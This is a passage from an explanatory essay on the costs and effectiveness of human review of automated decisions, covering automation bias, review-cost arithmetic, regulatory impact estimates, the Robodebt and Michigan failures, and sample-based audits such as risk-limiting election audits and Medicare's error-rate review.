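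A low override rate is weak evidence that reviewers miss mistakes, because the model may usually be right. Very short review times are stronger evidence. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment and takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, but a rejection can still leave the patient with the bill. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have caught almost none of the software's mistakes unless they had some other way to spot them.

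Police have accepted facial recognition matches from systems that were usually wrong. Green cites research in London in which officers judged a live system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly mistaken match from a system that the city's police chief has admitted is wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed sloppy investigators. Green sees a pattern in which the person who signs off on a decision takes the blame for a system that someone more senior chose to buy, so the senior people have less reason to fix it.

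### Why reviewers give in

Reviewers with more time than the Cigna doctors can still have too little. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to check a language model's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The researchers ran four small workshops to learn what reviewers need and did not measure how many mistakes they caught, but the reaction suggests that requiring reviewers to check everything can wear them out before they find many mistakes.

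A good model also makes careful checking feel pointless. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, twenty files contain one error on average, and an officer may stop looking after a few weeks. Dell'Acqua modeled this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. Improving the model can therefore lower *c* as well as *p*.

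Disagreeing with the machine can also be risky for the reviewer. If a loan officer overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender sees the loss and asks who approved the loan. If the officer lets a wrong refusal stand, usually nobody finds out. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright thinks this happened because judges are blamed less for a mistake when they followed the recommendation. That protection made judges more lenient, but for a loan officer whose screen shows a refusal, it would make refusing safer.

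In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, 13 professionals who took part in the Joint Research Centre's study described a subtler form of this pressure. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

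The information in the file also limits what reviewers can catch. An officer who sees only what the model saw can catch a mistake only by reading the same data better, which is what the lender bought the model to do. An officer who read "four months at address" would probably agree with the refusal over the renamed street.

Loss of skill makes the problem worse. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation takes over the easier parts of a job and leaves people with the hardest, while their skills decay from lack of practice. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, because the reviewer has to judge both the case and the machine. A bank that automates lending today may still have officers who remember how to assess an application by hand, but their successors may never learn.

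### Remedies that researchers have tried

The simplest remedy is to hide the machine's answer until reviewers have given their own, so that they can't start from the score and look for reasons to agree with it. Green cites two experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. One of them, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), compared several ways of presenting predictions about defendants and borrowers. The remedy turns each check into a full case review, which takes far more time than glancing at a score. It also leaves open what to do when the two answers differ. Reviewers who always insist on their own answer have a high catch rate but also a high false correction rate.

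Showing reviewers the model's reasons helped at one lender. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see which factors had driven the algorithm's recommendation. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that these evaluators didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were better. They noticed when the highlighted factors contradicted one another, and overruled the algorithm in those cases. The evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, refusing fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse.

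These evaluators knew how to read a loan file and could check the reasons against it, unlike the lay people in many experiments on explanations. Lu stresses that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small set of cases. The evaluators kept *f* low by leaving nearly all the other cases alone.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airports already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The invented lender could add 1,000 wrong decisions to the reviewers' queue and count how many they correct. If they correct 400, their catch rate on these is 40%. The lender would also have to include decisions it knows are right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them. Otherwise it might reward people for overturning everything.

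Reviewers may find planted errors easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this for AI that writes and checks software, and the arithmetic works for loans too. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the model's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently planted errors. If reviewers miss 90% of the model's own errors but 60% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, which means that they tend to miss the same things the model misses. They catch 10% of the model's errors, not the 40% you would estimate from the planted ones. Somebody has to search a sample of real decisions very carefully to measure the 90%, so planted errors can't replace that work. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check, which is a further argument for hiding the verdict from reviewers.

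Green reports that automation bias persists even when reviewers are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Some agencies make staff justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a policy Green lists as worth testing. This would presumably reduce careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the machine more work than agreeing, so it might lower *c* along with *f*. Requiring a written reason for agreeing as well would remove that imbalance but add paperwork.

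The law often relies on giving reviewers protected authority to override the machine, but the evidence that this works is indirect. Green points out that judges already have this authority and that most evidence shows them using it badly. Albright's result suggests that whether reviewers override depends on blame as well as formal power. If a lender promised not to count defaults on overturned refusals against the loan officer, officers would probably overturn more of them. Whether that helped would depend on their judgement. In the mid-Atlantic city, the typical judge would have made more mistakes by overriding more often.

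Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that its reviewers improve decisions. A lender that plants errors to test its reviewers and draws a few unbiased samples could meet that requirement fairly easily.

### What the model doesn't know

Extra information helps a reviewer only if they can tell which parts of it matter. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm were no better than their colleagues at reading the data it used. Both groups overrode it at similar rates, for defendants who looked similar in that data, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and a defendant's ability to pay, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked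 in law enforcement.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found something similar in an experiment with radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Giving them an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them information about the patient's context did. Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores calls about possible child neglect. Green reports that staff overruled many of its errors. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Virginia's risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but many didn't. The same judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

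The missing information for the woman with the renamed street is an electricity bill. An officer won't find it by rereading her file, but will by phoning her and asking how long she has lived there. Calls like this help officers catch more errors in the data while reversing few correct decisions, because they overturn refusals on evidence rather than on a hasty reviewer's hunch. A law that requires "human review" without saying that the reviewer must contact the applicant, or at least look at what she sends in, misses the cases where a person has the clearest advantage over the machine.

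Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed the records of a small-business lender whose officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to the lender's profits when they collected and used "soft" information, the kind learned by talking to a business owner rather than from a database. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. For instance, an officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan may too readily believe a customer's story, and the lender has no simple way to check what the officer heard.

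## What does it cost to have people check every decision?

A reviewer who phones an applicant to ask how long she has lived at her address needs a few extra minutes, and a lender with a million applications a year has to pay for those minutes a million times. The yearly cost of hand audits is:

N × s × t × w + F

Here N is the number of decisions, s is the share that people review, t is the hours per review, and w is a reviewer's hourly cost. F is fixed costs such as software, training and record-keeping, which the lender pays no matter how many decisions people review.

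Suppose the invented lender's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each file and cost €32 an hour, the rate used in the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* for the European Commission (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). Each review then costs €8. Reviewing all 1,000,000 decisions takes 250,000 hours and costs €8 million before fixed costs. At 1,600 hours a year each, the lender needs about 156 full-time reviewers.

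The lender can cut this cost by reviewing fewer files. If it refuses 30% of applicants and reviews only those decisions, it pays €2.4 million. If it reviews refusals only when applicants ask, as European privacy law allows, and 5% of refused applicants do, it reviews 15,000 files and pays €120,000.

The time per review matters as much as the number of files, and most laws leave it open.

| Time per review | Hours for 1,000,000 files | Cost at €32 an hour |
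|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds, the average for Cigna's doctors | 333 | €10,700 |
| 15 seconds, roughly what Faas and colleagues allowed for each test answer | 4,167 | €133,000 |
| 3 minutes | 50,000 | €1.6 million |
| 15 minutes | 250,000 | €8 million |
| 1 hour, with a phone call and new documents | 1,000,000 | €32 million |

If a law required a human to review every decision but didn't specify what the reviewer must read, it could cost this lender €10,700 or €32 million. Opponents will tend to quote the higher figure, and a company that wants to comply cheaply will aim for the lower one.

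The hourly cost depends on who does the work. An American assessment of privacy rules lists average hourly wages in early 2023 of $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. At those wages, a million 15-minute reviews would cost about $6.5 million if done by office staff, $10.7 million by compliance officers and $25.2 million by lawyers, before payroll taxes and pensions. Laws that require a trained reviewer with the authority to change the decision, as Colorado's will, discourage employers from using the lowest-paid staff.

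Fixed costs hardly matter to a large lender, but they can make up much of a small lender's bill. Suppose software and training cost €8,000 a year. That would add 0.1% to the invented lender's €8 million bill. A lender with 1,000 applications would pay €8,000 for the reviews, so the fixed costs would double its bill.

The formula leaves out the harm that delay can do. In a consultation summarised by Renda and colleagues, some companies told the Commission that human oversight does most harm where a system must react quickly, as in avoiding an accident or trading shares at high speed. By contrast, an applicant for a €10,000 loan can usually wait a day.

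### What people pay for a review now

Whether €8 is a lot depends on how much the decision is worth. If the invented lender passes all €8 million on to its 700,000 successful applicants, each pays €11.43. That is about 0.1% of a €10,000 loan, and less than 4% of the €300 the lender earns on a loan like the one it refused the woman whose street had been renamed.

A short review would add little to the cost of making a mortgage. The Mortgage Bankers Association, an American trade body, put the average cost of producing a home loan at about $11,000 in 2024. Much of that goes on sales commissions and other work unrelated to checking, so it is a poor guide to the price of a review, but an hour of checking would add well under 1% to the total.

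Moderating social media is at the other extreme, because a platform earns very little from each post. In 2022 TIME reported that moderators in Nairobi who checked Facebook posts for the contractor Sama took home as little as $1.50 an hour, and that managers expected a decision in about 50 seconds. At that wage and speed, a decision costs about two cents in pay. Appeals cost far more. European law lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. When one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, opened in 2024, it charged the platform €95 a case and the user €5.

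Medical billing disputes in the United States cost even more. When an insurer and a doctor disagree over a surprise bill, federal rules let them go to an arbitrator, who in 2024 could charge between $200 and $840 per case. Each side also paid the government $115.

These prices suggest that €8 is too low for a proper appeal. It pays for a quarter of an hour of someone's time, while a €95 fee also has to cover the office, software, managers, lawyers and hours when too few cases come in. If the invented lender sent its 15,000 requests to an outside body at €95 each, it would pay about €1.4 million instead of €120,000. An in-house team working full-time on similar files would cost less than €95 a file, but probably more than €8.

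Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, receives about a billion claims a year, and its contractors check well under 1% of them by hand. Medicare loses money whenever it overpays a claim, so it has a reason to check them. The low rate suggests that organizations that pay for reviews out of their own budgets don't find it worthwhile to review everything.

### The price of one correction

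The total bill says little about whether the reviews are worth having. A more useful figure is the cost of each error that reviewers put right. If they read every file, it is the cost of one review divided by the share of reviews that correct something:

(t × w) ÷ (p × c)

The invented lender's model has a 5% error rate, and its reviewers catch 40% of the errors. At €8 per review, each correction costs €8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4), or €400. The lender spends €8 million to correct 20,000 decisions.

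This estimate leaves out any new errors the reviewers make. If they also overturn 1% of the correct decisions, they add 9,500 wrong ones, and the net gain falls to 10,500 correct decisions at a cost of €762 each.

Halving the review time lowers the cost per correction only if the catch rate falls by less than half. Suppose that with 30 minutes and a phone call, reviewers catch 80% of errors instead of 40%. The bill doubles to €16 million, but so does the number of corrections, so each still costs €400.

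The cost per correction also rises as the model improves, because reviewers read more correct decisions for every error they catch. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, each correction costs €100 when the model's error rate is 20% and €2,000 when it is 1%.

Whether that is too much depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. The wrong refusal over the renamed street cost the applicant €1,200 in extra interest and the lender €300 in lost profit, €1,500 in all. If every error did that much damage and reviewers never overturned a correct decision, reviewing every file would pay as long as the model was wrong more than about 1.3% of the time. If reviewers do overturn some correct decisions, the break-even error rate is higher. A wrongly denied cancer treatment does so much more harm than a wrongly refused loan that reviewing every denial can be worthwhile even when the model is rarely wrong.

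A lender that counts only its own €300, though, loses money on every correction at €400.

Review on request seems cheap at €120,000, mostly because it corrects so few mistakes. Suppose that 25,000 of the invented lender's 300,000 refusals are wrong. Reviewing every refusal corrects 10,000 of these mistakes at €240 each. If the people who ask for a review are no more likely than others to have a good case, their 15,000 requests lead to 500 corrections, also at €240 each. The other 24,500 people stay wrongly refused. In practice, people with a good case probably ask more often, because some, like the woman with the renamed street, know that their records are wrong. That would make each correction cheaper, but it wouldn't help people who never learn that they can ask.

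### What the official estimates count

Governments have published estimates of what rules on automated decisions will cost. Per system or per business, these estimates are at least 200 times lower than €8 million, mainly because they cover different costs.

Renda and colleagues estimated that human oversight under the EU's AI Act would cost €7,764 a year for each AI system. This includes €6,400 for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of staff time at €32 an hour. At €8 a file, the invented lender could review about 970 decisions for €7,764, which is the number its model makes in eight and a half hours.

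According to the study, the figure is so uncertain because "human oversight" could mean several things, from an official who must approve every rejection of a social security claim to somebody who watches a running system and can stop it. The researchers didn't know which of these lawmakers would require in which case, so they used one average for all systems. A tenth of a data scientist is a reasonable guess for somebody who watches a dashboard, but it is too low by a factor of several hundred for a bank that must approve each refusal by hand.

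The €7,764 is the same however many decisions the system makes. Elsewhere, the study allows 30 hours of staff time for answering customer queries, whether the system handles a hundred people or a million.

California's first estimate has the same gap. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the state privacy agency's draft rules. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed that each business would need a software developer, at $91.14 an hour, for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They had no count of the businesses that use such technology, so they calculated the total for a quarter, half and all of the 52,326 businesses that the state's privacy law covers. The average of the three totals is $835 million in the first year. They expected later years to cost 15% to 30% of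 that, or $125 million to $250 million.

Developers' hours are a sensible measure of the cost of much of what the draft required, such as notices, a way to opt out and a way to request information. But the draft also let a business refuse an opt-out if it let people appeal to a human. The cost of appeals depends on how many people appeal, which the estimate doesn't take into account.

The estimated cost of the final rules is much lower. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that only 10% of the covered businesses, or 5,233, will have to follow the rules on automated decisions, and that this will cost them $447.7 million in total over ten years. That is about $85,600 per business, or $8,600 a year. Like the earlier guess, the 10% rests on the agency's own judgement, but it is more plausible. In Britain, 1% of all businesses and 10% of large ones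 reported using automated decisions in 2024, according to figures quoted by the ICO.

The estimate fell because the agency narrowed its definition of the technology covered. Earlier drafts included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final version includes only technology that replaces or substantially replaces one (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*). A business whose staff properly analyse each output therefore falls outside both the rules and the estimate. If a company hired 156 reviewers to escape the rules, the $447.7 million would not include their wages. Hardly any company would do that to avoid costs of $8,600 a year, but many already employ people who make decisions with a model's help, and the estimate leaves out the cost of their work.

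California's estimate of the benefits also puts no dollar value on a refusal that a human reviewer overturns. The California Privacy Protection Agency expects its whole package of privacy rules to save businesses $282 billion over ten years, all of it from less cybercrime, and credits this to the rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Most of the package's costs aren't for automated decisions either, since cybersecurity audits make up 71% of them. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business will pay $6,058 to $65,312 at first and $20,431 a year after that, but those figures can't be used as the cost of human review.

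In Britain, the ICO's draft assessment of its new guidance on automated decisions estimates only the cost of reading the guidance. At 75 words a minute, a manager would need 3 hours and 10 minutes to read its 14,184 words, which costs £111 at £35 an hour. The ICO calls this a lower bound, since several teams in a large organisation will have to read it. It also lists the cost of handling people's requests but gives no figure, because it attributes that cost mostly to the legislation rather than its guidance.

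That is a defensible way to assess a guidance document. California's economists also subtracted whatever existing law already required, and the European study discounted what companies do anyway. Each sponsor had to estimate how much one new document would add to costs, so a legislator cannot learn from any of these estimates what it would cost to have people check decisions.

| Estimate | What it prices | Cost | 15-minute reviews it would buy at its own hourly rate |
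|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, EU AI Act | Human oversight of one system for a year | €7,764 | 970 |
| Behnke and colleagues, California's draft rules | A developer's time per business, first year | $21,874–32,810 | 960–1,440 |
| ICO, British guidance | One manager reading the guidance once | £111 | 12 |
| Invented lender | A review of every decision for a year | €8 million | 1,000,000 |

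### Thirty-one billion euros or four

Lobbyists and researchers have disputed these estimates, mostly over how many companies they apply to. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, calculated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It said a small firm could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

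Both figures appear in the study by Renda and colleagues. Its highest projection for the EU rises from €2.7 billion in 2021 to €11.4 billion in 2025, for a five-year total of €31.3 billion. That projection assumes that every AI system in Europe must meet the requirements and that no company already does any of the work. The €400,000 matches the top of the study's range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees that has to build a quality-management system from nothing and then get a product approved.

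That September, researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, replied that the Center had misread it. The Act imposes these duties only on high-risk systems, and many companies already test their models and keep records. For that narrower case, the study separately projects a total of €4.4 billion from 2021 to 2025, including the cost of official approval. That is about a seventh of the Center's figure.

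CEPS interpreted its own numbers correctly. But a company that uses a high-risk system and doesn't already do any of the work faces the higher cost per system, so the Center's warning about small firms is partly justified. Both sides used the same figure for human review, €7,764. If lawmakers had taken "human oversight" to mean a person checking every lending decision, a single large lender would have had to pay a thousand times that amount, and both totals would have been too low.

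Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, reviewed the California Privacy Protection Agency's impact assessment on behalf of the California Chamber of Commerce. They expected a "substantial net loss" to businesses, consumers and governments in the short and long term, and disputed the conclusion that savings would eventually far exceed costs. CalChamber (2025) summarised their report as showing that the agency had drastically underestimated the costs.

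After the agency narrowed its draft in the spring of 2025, the expected first-year cost of the whole package fell by 64%, from about $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The National Law Review reported an 83% cut in the expected cost of the rules on automated decisions, which left $143 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still objected that the rules would cost much more than that.

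That $143 million is 5,233 businesses multiplied by $27,342, the midpoint of the 2024 range. So the agency cut its estimate by counting fewer businesses and left the developer's 240 to 360 hours unchanged. The Chamber may well be right about businesses that receive many appeals, though it has an interest in a high figure. At the invented lender's €8 a review, a company with 100 appeals a year would pay €800, while one with 50,000 would pay €400,000.

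### Fifty hours to read a million tokens

Language models make the gap between the cost of producing a decision and the cost of checking it much wider. A model writes text in fragments called tokens, and a million tokens of English is about 750,000 words. Somebody reading 250 words a minute without breaks would need 50 hours to read them, which would cost €1,600 at €32 an hour.

Even that speed is more realistic for a novel than for a loan file. At 75 words a minute, the speed the ICO assumes for reading its guidance, reading the same text takes 167 hours and costs about €5,300.

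Generating text costs far less than having a person read it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's list price for a million tokens of output from GPT-5 was $10, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5 was $25. Prices vary between models and change often, but a developer would have to charge about €1,600 per million tokens for generating the text to cost as much as having someone read it once. Lower prices wouldn't reduce the 50 hours a person needs to read that much text.

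Suppose the invented lender replaces its model with a language model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 750 words, about each applicant. At $25 per million tokens, generating a year's reasoning would cost roughly €22,000. Having people read all of it would take three minutes a file and cost €1.6 million at the faster speed, or ten minutes a file and €5.3 million at the slower speed. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens about each applicant, which reasoning models can easily do, reading at the faster speed would take half an hour a file and cost €16 million.

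A reviewer who has read all of the model's reasoning still hasn't opened the applicant's file, and the reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the model's decision. If reviewers have only 15 minutes, reading the reasoning leaves them less time to check evidence such as the electricity bill. A lender could reasonably tell them to skip the reasoning and read the evidence first.

This arithmetic is the strongest practical objection to a law requiring people to read everything a model writes, but it is a much weaker objection to one requiring them to check decisions. A refusal takes one line, however long the reasoning behind it, and a reviewer can judge it from the applicant's documents.

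### What it costs when nobody checks

Two governments saved money on checking but ended up paying more as a result. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used software to look for welfare overpayments in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency.

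The method fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between January and June, loses his job, and properly claims benefits from July to December. The software assumes he earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when he had no work, and concludes he owes money. Before Robodebt, staff would normally have asked his employer for payslips, but under the scheme he had to prove the software wrong himself.

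In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The commission also heard from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

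Checking the cases by hand would have been much cheaper. If an official had spent a full working day on each of those 433,000 people, at an assumed A$450 a day, the checks would have cost about A$195 million, roughly a third of the net loss. This comparison slightly overstates the value of hand audits, because the fault lay in the method. Officials who asked for payslips would have found the flaw within a few files, but officials ordered to accept the averaged income would have confirmed the debts.

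In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software that accused people of fraud. For almost two years, it often did so without any human involvement. People who lost their cases had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount. The agency later had 22,427 of the fully automated findings reviewed, and 93% were wrong. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

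Reviewing each of those 22,427 cases for 15 minutes would have cost about €180,000 at the invented lender's rates. Because 93% of the findings were wrong, even reviewers who caught only 40% of the errors would have corrected one for about every €22 spent. But they would have had to examine each case properly. The state found that 44% of the findings made with some staff involvement were also wrong.

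Such a check costs little per correction because the software made so many errors. An agency that believes its software is good will expect each correction to cost far more. Michigan learned the true cost only when people went back through the files, though checking a few hundred would have been enough to show that something was badly wrong.

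## How many decisions must be checked to know whether a system works?

The number of decisions to check depends mostly on how often the system errs and how precisely the auditor wants to know its error rate. Michigan's fraud software was wrong in 93% of the fully automated findings that people later reviewed. If an official had carefully checked two of those findings, picked at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake would have been 99.5%. A lender's model errs far less often, so its auditor needs a larger sample, but still a small fraction of a million files.

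### From 299 files to 300,000

Suppose 1% of a lender's decisions are wrong and an auditor picks files at random. Each file has a 99% chance of containing a right decision. The chance that two files are both right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance that *n* files are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor wants that chance to be 5% or less, so that a model this bad would rarely produce a clean sample:

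0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

An auditor needs to carefully check at least 299 random files and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For other low error rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives approximately the number of files needed.

With a 5% error rate, the auditor will almost certainly find errors and will want to know how common they are. The share of wrong decisions in a random sample varies around the true rate, *p*. In about 95% of samples it falls within this distance of *p*:

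1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. To get within one percentage point of a 5% rate, the auditor sets the distance to 0.01 and solves for *n*:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The auditor has to guess *p* beforehand. If the true rate turns out to be 10%, checking the same 1,825 files measures it to within about 1.4 percentage points.

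At the 15 minutes and €32 an hour assumed earlier, each file costs the invented lender €8.

| What the invented lender wants | Files | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing an error if 1% of decisions are wrong | 299 | €2,400 |
| A 5% error rate measured to within one point | 1,825 | €14,600 |
| The same rate to within half a point | 7,300 | €58,400 |
| The rate to within one point in each of 20 groups of applicants | 36,500 | €292,000 |
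| A 95% chance of seeing an error that strikes once in 100,000 decisions | about 300,000 | €2.4 million |
| A review of every decision | 1,000,000 | €8 million |

The number of decisions the model makes hardly affects the sample sizes in the first few rows. A lender with ten million applications would also need to check 1,825 files. A lender with only 1,000 applications would need to check about 650 of them for the same precision, so sampling saves a small lender much less work.

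Finding rare errors this way takes a lot of reading. If renamed streets mislead the model ten times a year, the lender has to read about 259,000 of its million files for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In Georgia's 2026 midterm election, a company that audited the 4.2 million ballots found 204 ballot images with discrepancies, or one in about 20,600, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). People picking ballots at random would have had to read roughly 62,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

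### Reading ballots to test the scanners

Several American states already require people to check samples of a machine's work. Scanners count most paper ballots in the United States, and in a risk-limiting audit people examine randomly chosen ballots to test whether the scanners got the winner right. McBurnett (2023), who worked on the software for Colorado's audits, explains in *Colorado's Risk-Limiting Tabulation Audits* that an audit with a 3% risk limit would catch a wrong outcome at least 97 times out of 100.

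Since 2017, Colorado law (*1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits*, eBenchbook) has required every county to run a risk-limiting audit after each primary and general election, unless the secretary of state grants a waiver. The state gives each county a list of specific ballots, and a bipartisan board reads them and enters the voters' marks into a program that compares them with what the scanner recorded.

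The closer the race, the more ballots auditors must check. Suppose scanners count 100,000 ballots as 55,000 for one candidate and 45,000 for the other. If the declared winner really lost, the scanners must have given at least 5,000 votes, or 5%, to the wrong candidate. By the reasoning behind the 299 files, 69 random ballots would then have a 97% chance of including at least one misread ballot. If the count were 50,500 to 49,500, misreading 0.5% of ballots could have changed the winner, and auditors would need 700 ballots for the same chance. Real audits use more cautious formulas, and auditors draw more ballots if they find too many discrepancies.

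Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that the county's board checked 289 of about 100,000 ballots and found no discrepancies. By McBurnett's count, audits across Colorado in 2022 checked 6,454 of 3.5 million ballot cards, or 0.2%.

A sample with no errors can also be too small to mean much. Arvada, Colorado, elected its mayor in 2023 by a margin of about 1%. Auditors in its main county checked 46 ballots from that race, and all of them matched the scanners' readings. McBurnett still put the measured risk at about 80%. If the scanners had misread just enough ballots to change the winner, 46 random ballots would all have matched about 79% of the time.

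Other laws set a fixed percentage instead. Wyoming had its counties hand-count 5% of the ballots in certain races in 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes a risk-limiting audit alongside an older duty to recount 2% of ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer. A fixed percentage is easy to write into law, but it can require too many checks at a large lender and too few at a small one. For the invented lender, 5% would mean checking 50,000 files at a cost of €400,000, far more than it needs for a good estimate of its overall error rate. For a lender with 1,000 applications, it would mean checking 50 files, which could measure a 5% error rate only to within about six percentage points.

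The hand counts are cheap, costing four Wyoming counties from nearly $70 to roughly $500 each, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). A close race costs more to audit. Before Colorado's first statewide audit, the Douglas County Clerk and Recorder (2017) estimated that auditing 5,368 ballots to a 99% confidence level would take 1,583 hours and cost $22,465. That is about 18 minutes and $4.18 a ballot, including preparation, so finding and checking one ballot takes about as long as the hypothetical lender allows for a loan file.

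### Medicare's yearly sample

Medicare's error-rate review looks more like an audit of lending decisions, because the reviewers must judge whether a claim met the rules. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires federal agencies to estimate their improper payments every year. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes its method in *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program*. It draws a random sample of about 37,500 claims a year, down from 50,000 for the 2024 report, out of more than a billion. It divides the claims by type before drawing, so that the sample includes enough of each. It asks the doctor, hospital or supplier for the medical records, and nurses, doctors and certified coders decide whether Medicare should have paid.

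If no records arrive in time, the claim counts as an error. This makes the error rate higher than the share of payments that were actually wrong, and CMS stresses that the rate doesn't measure fraud. But the rule would help in a lending audit, because a lender couldn't improve its score by losing files.

The government requires a margin of error of no more than three percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. If all claims were worth the same, a sample of about 260 would be enough. CMS needs many more, partly because claims vary widely in value and partly because it wants separate rates for different claim types and contractors. From 1996 to 2002 the health department's inspector general used a sample of about 6,000 claims, which was too small to give rates by contractor or type of provider, according to CMS's history of the programme.

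The latest figures show why a breakdown by type of claim is worth paying for. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts the improper payment rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 6.55%, or $28.83 billion. The rate was 3.15% for hospital inpatient claims but 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. Equipment and supplies are a small part of spending, so their high rate barely raises the average.

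HigherGov's federal contract record *GS00F297CA-75FCMC26F0007* shows that CMS hired the company Serco in November 2025 to do the reviews for up to $109.9 million over seven years. That is at most $15.7 million a year, or about $420 for each of 37,500 claims. These figures exclude other contractors' work and what hospitals and doctors spend finding the records. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) records $90.1 million for error-rate measurement in fiscal year 2024, but under a heading that also includes health insurance marketplaces.

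Medicare's price of $420 a file suggests that €8 is far too little for a sample that has to stand up to challenge. At that price, the invented lender would pay about $760,000 for 1,825 files. That is many times the €14,600 in the table, but still a small part of what a 15-minute look at every file would cost.

### How a sample goes wrong

The formulas assume that whoever checks a file always gets it right, but reviewers make mistakes. In Campbell County, Wyoming, auditors found ten discrepancies, all of them mistakes by the people counting. McBurnett's tentative breakdown of Colorado's 2022 audit lists 186 discrepancies among 233,223 votes. In 116 cases the auditors had the wrong ballot, and in 44 the audit board made some other error. Only six came from limitations of the voting system. Medicare's reviewers also get some claims wrong. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found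 that counting denials overturned on appeal after the deadline would have lowered the reported error rate for 2009 from 7.8% to 7.2%.

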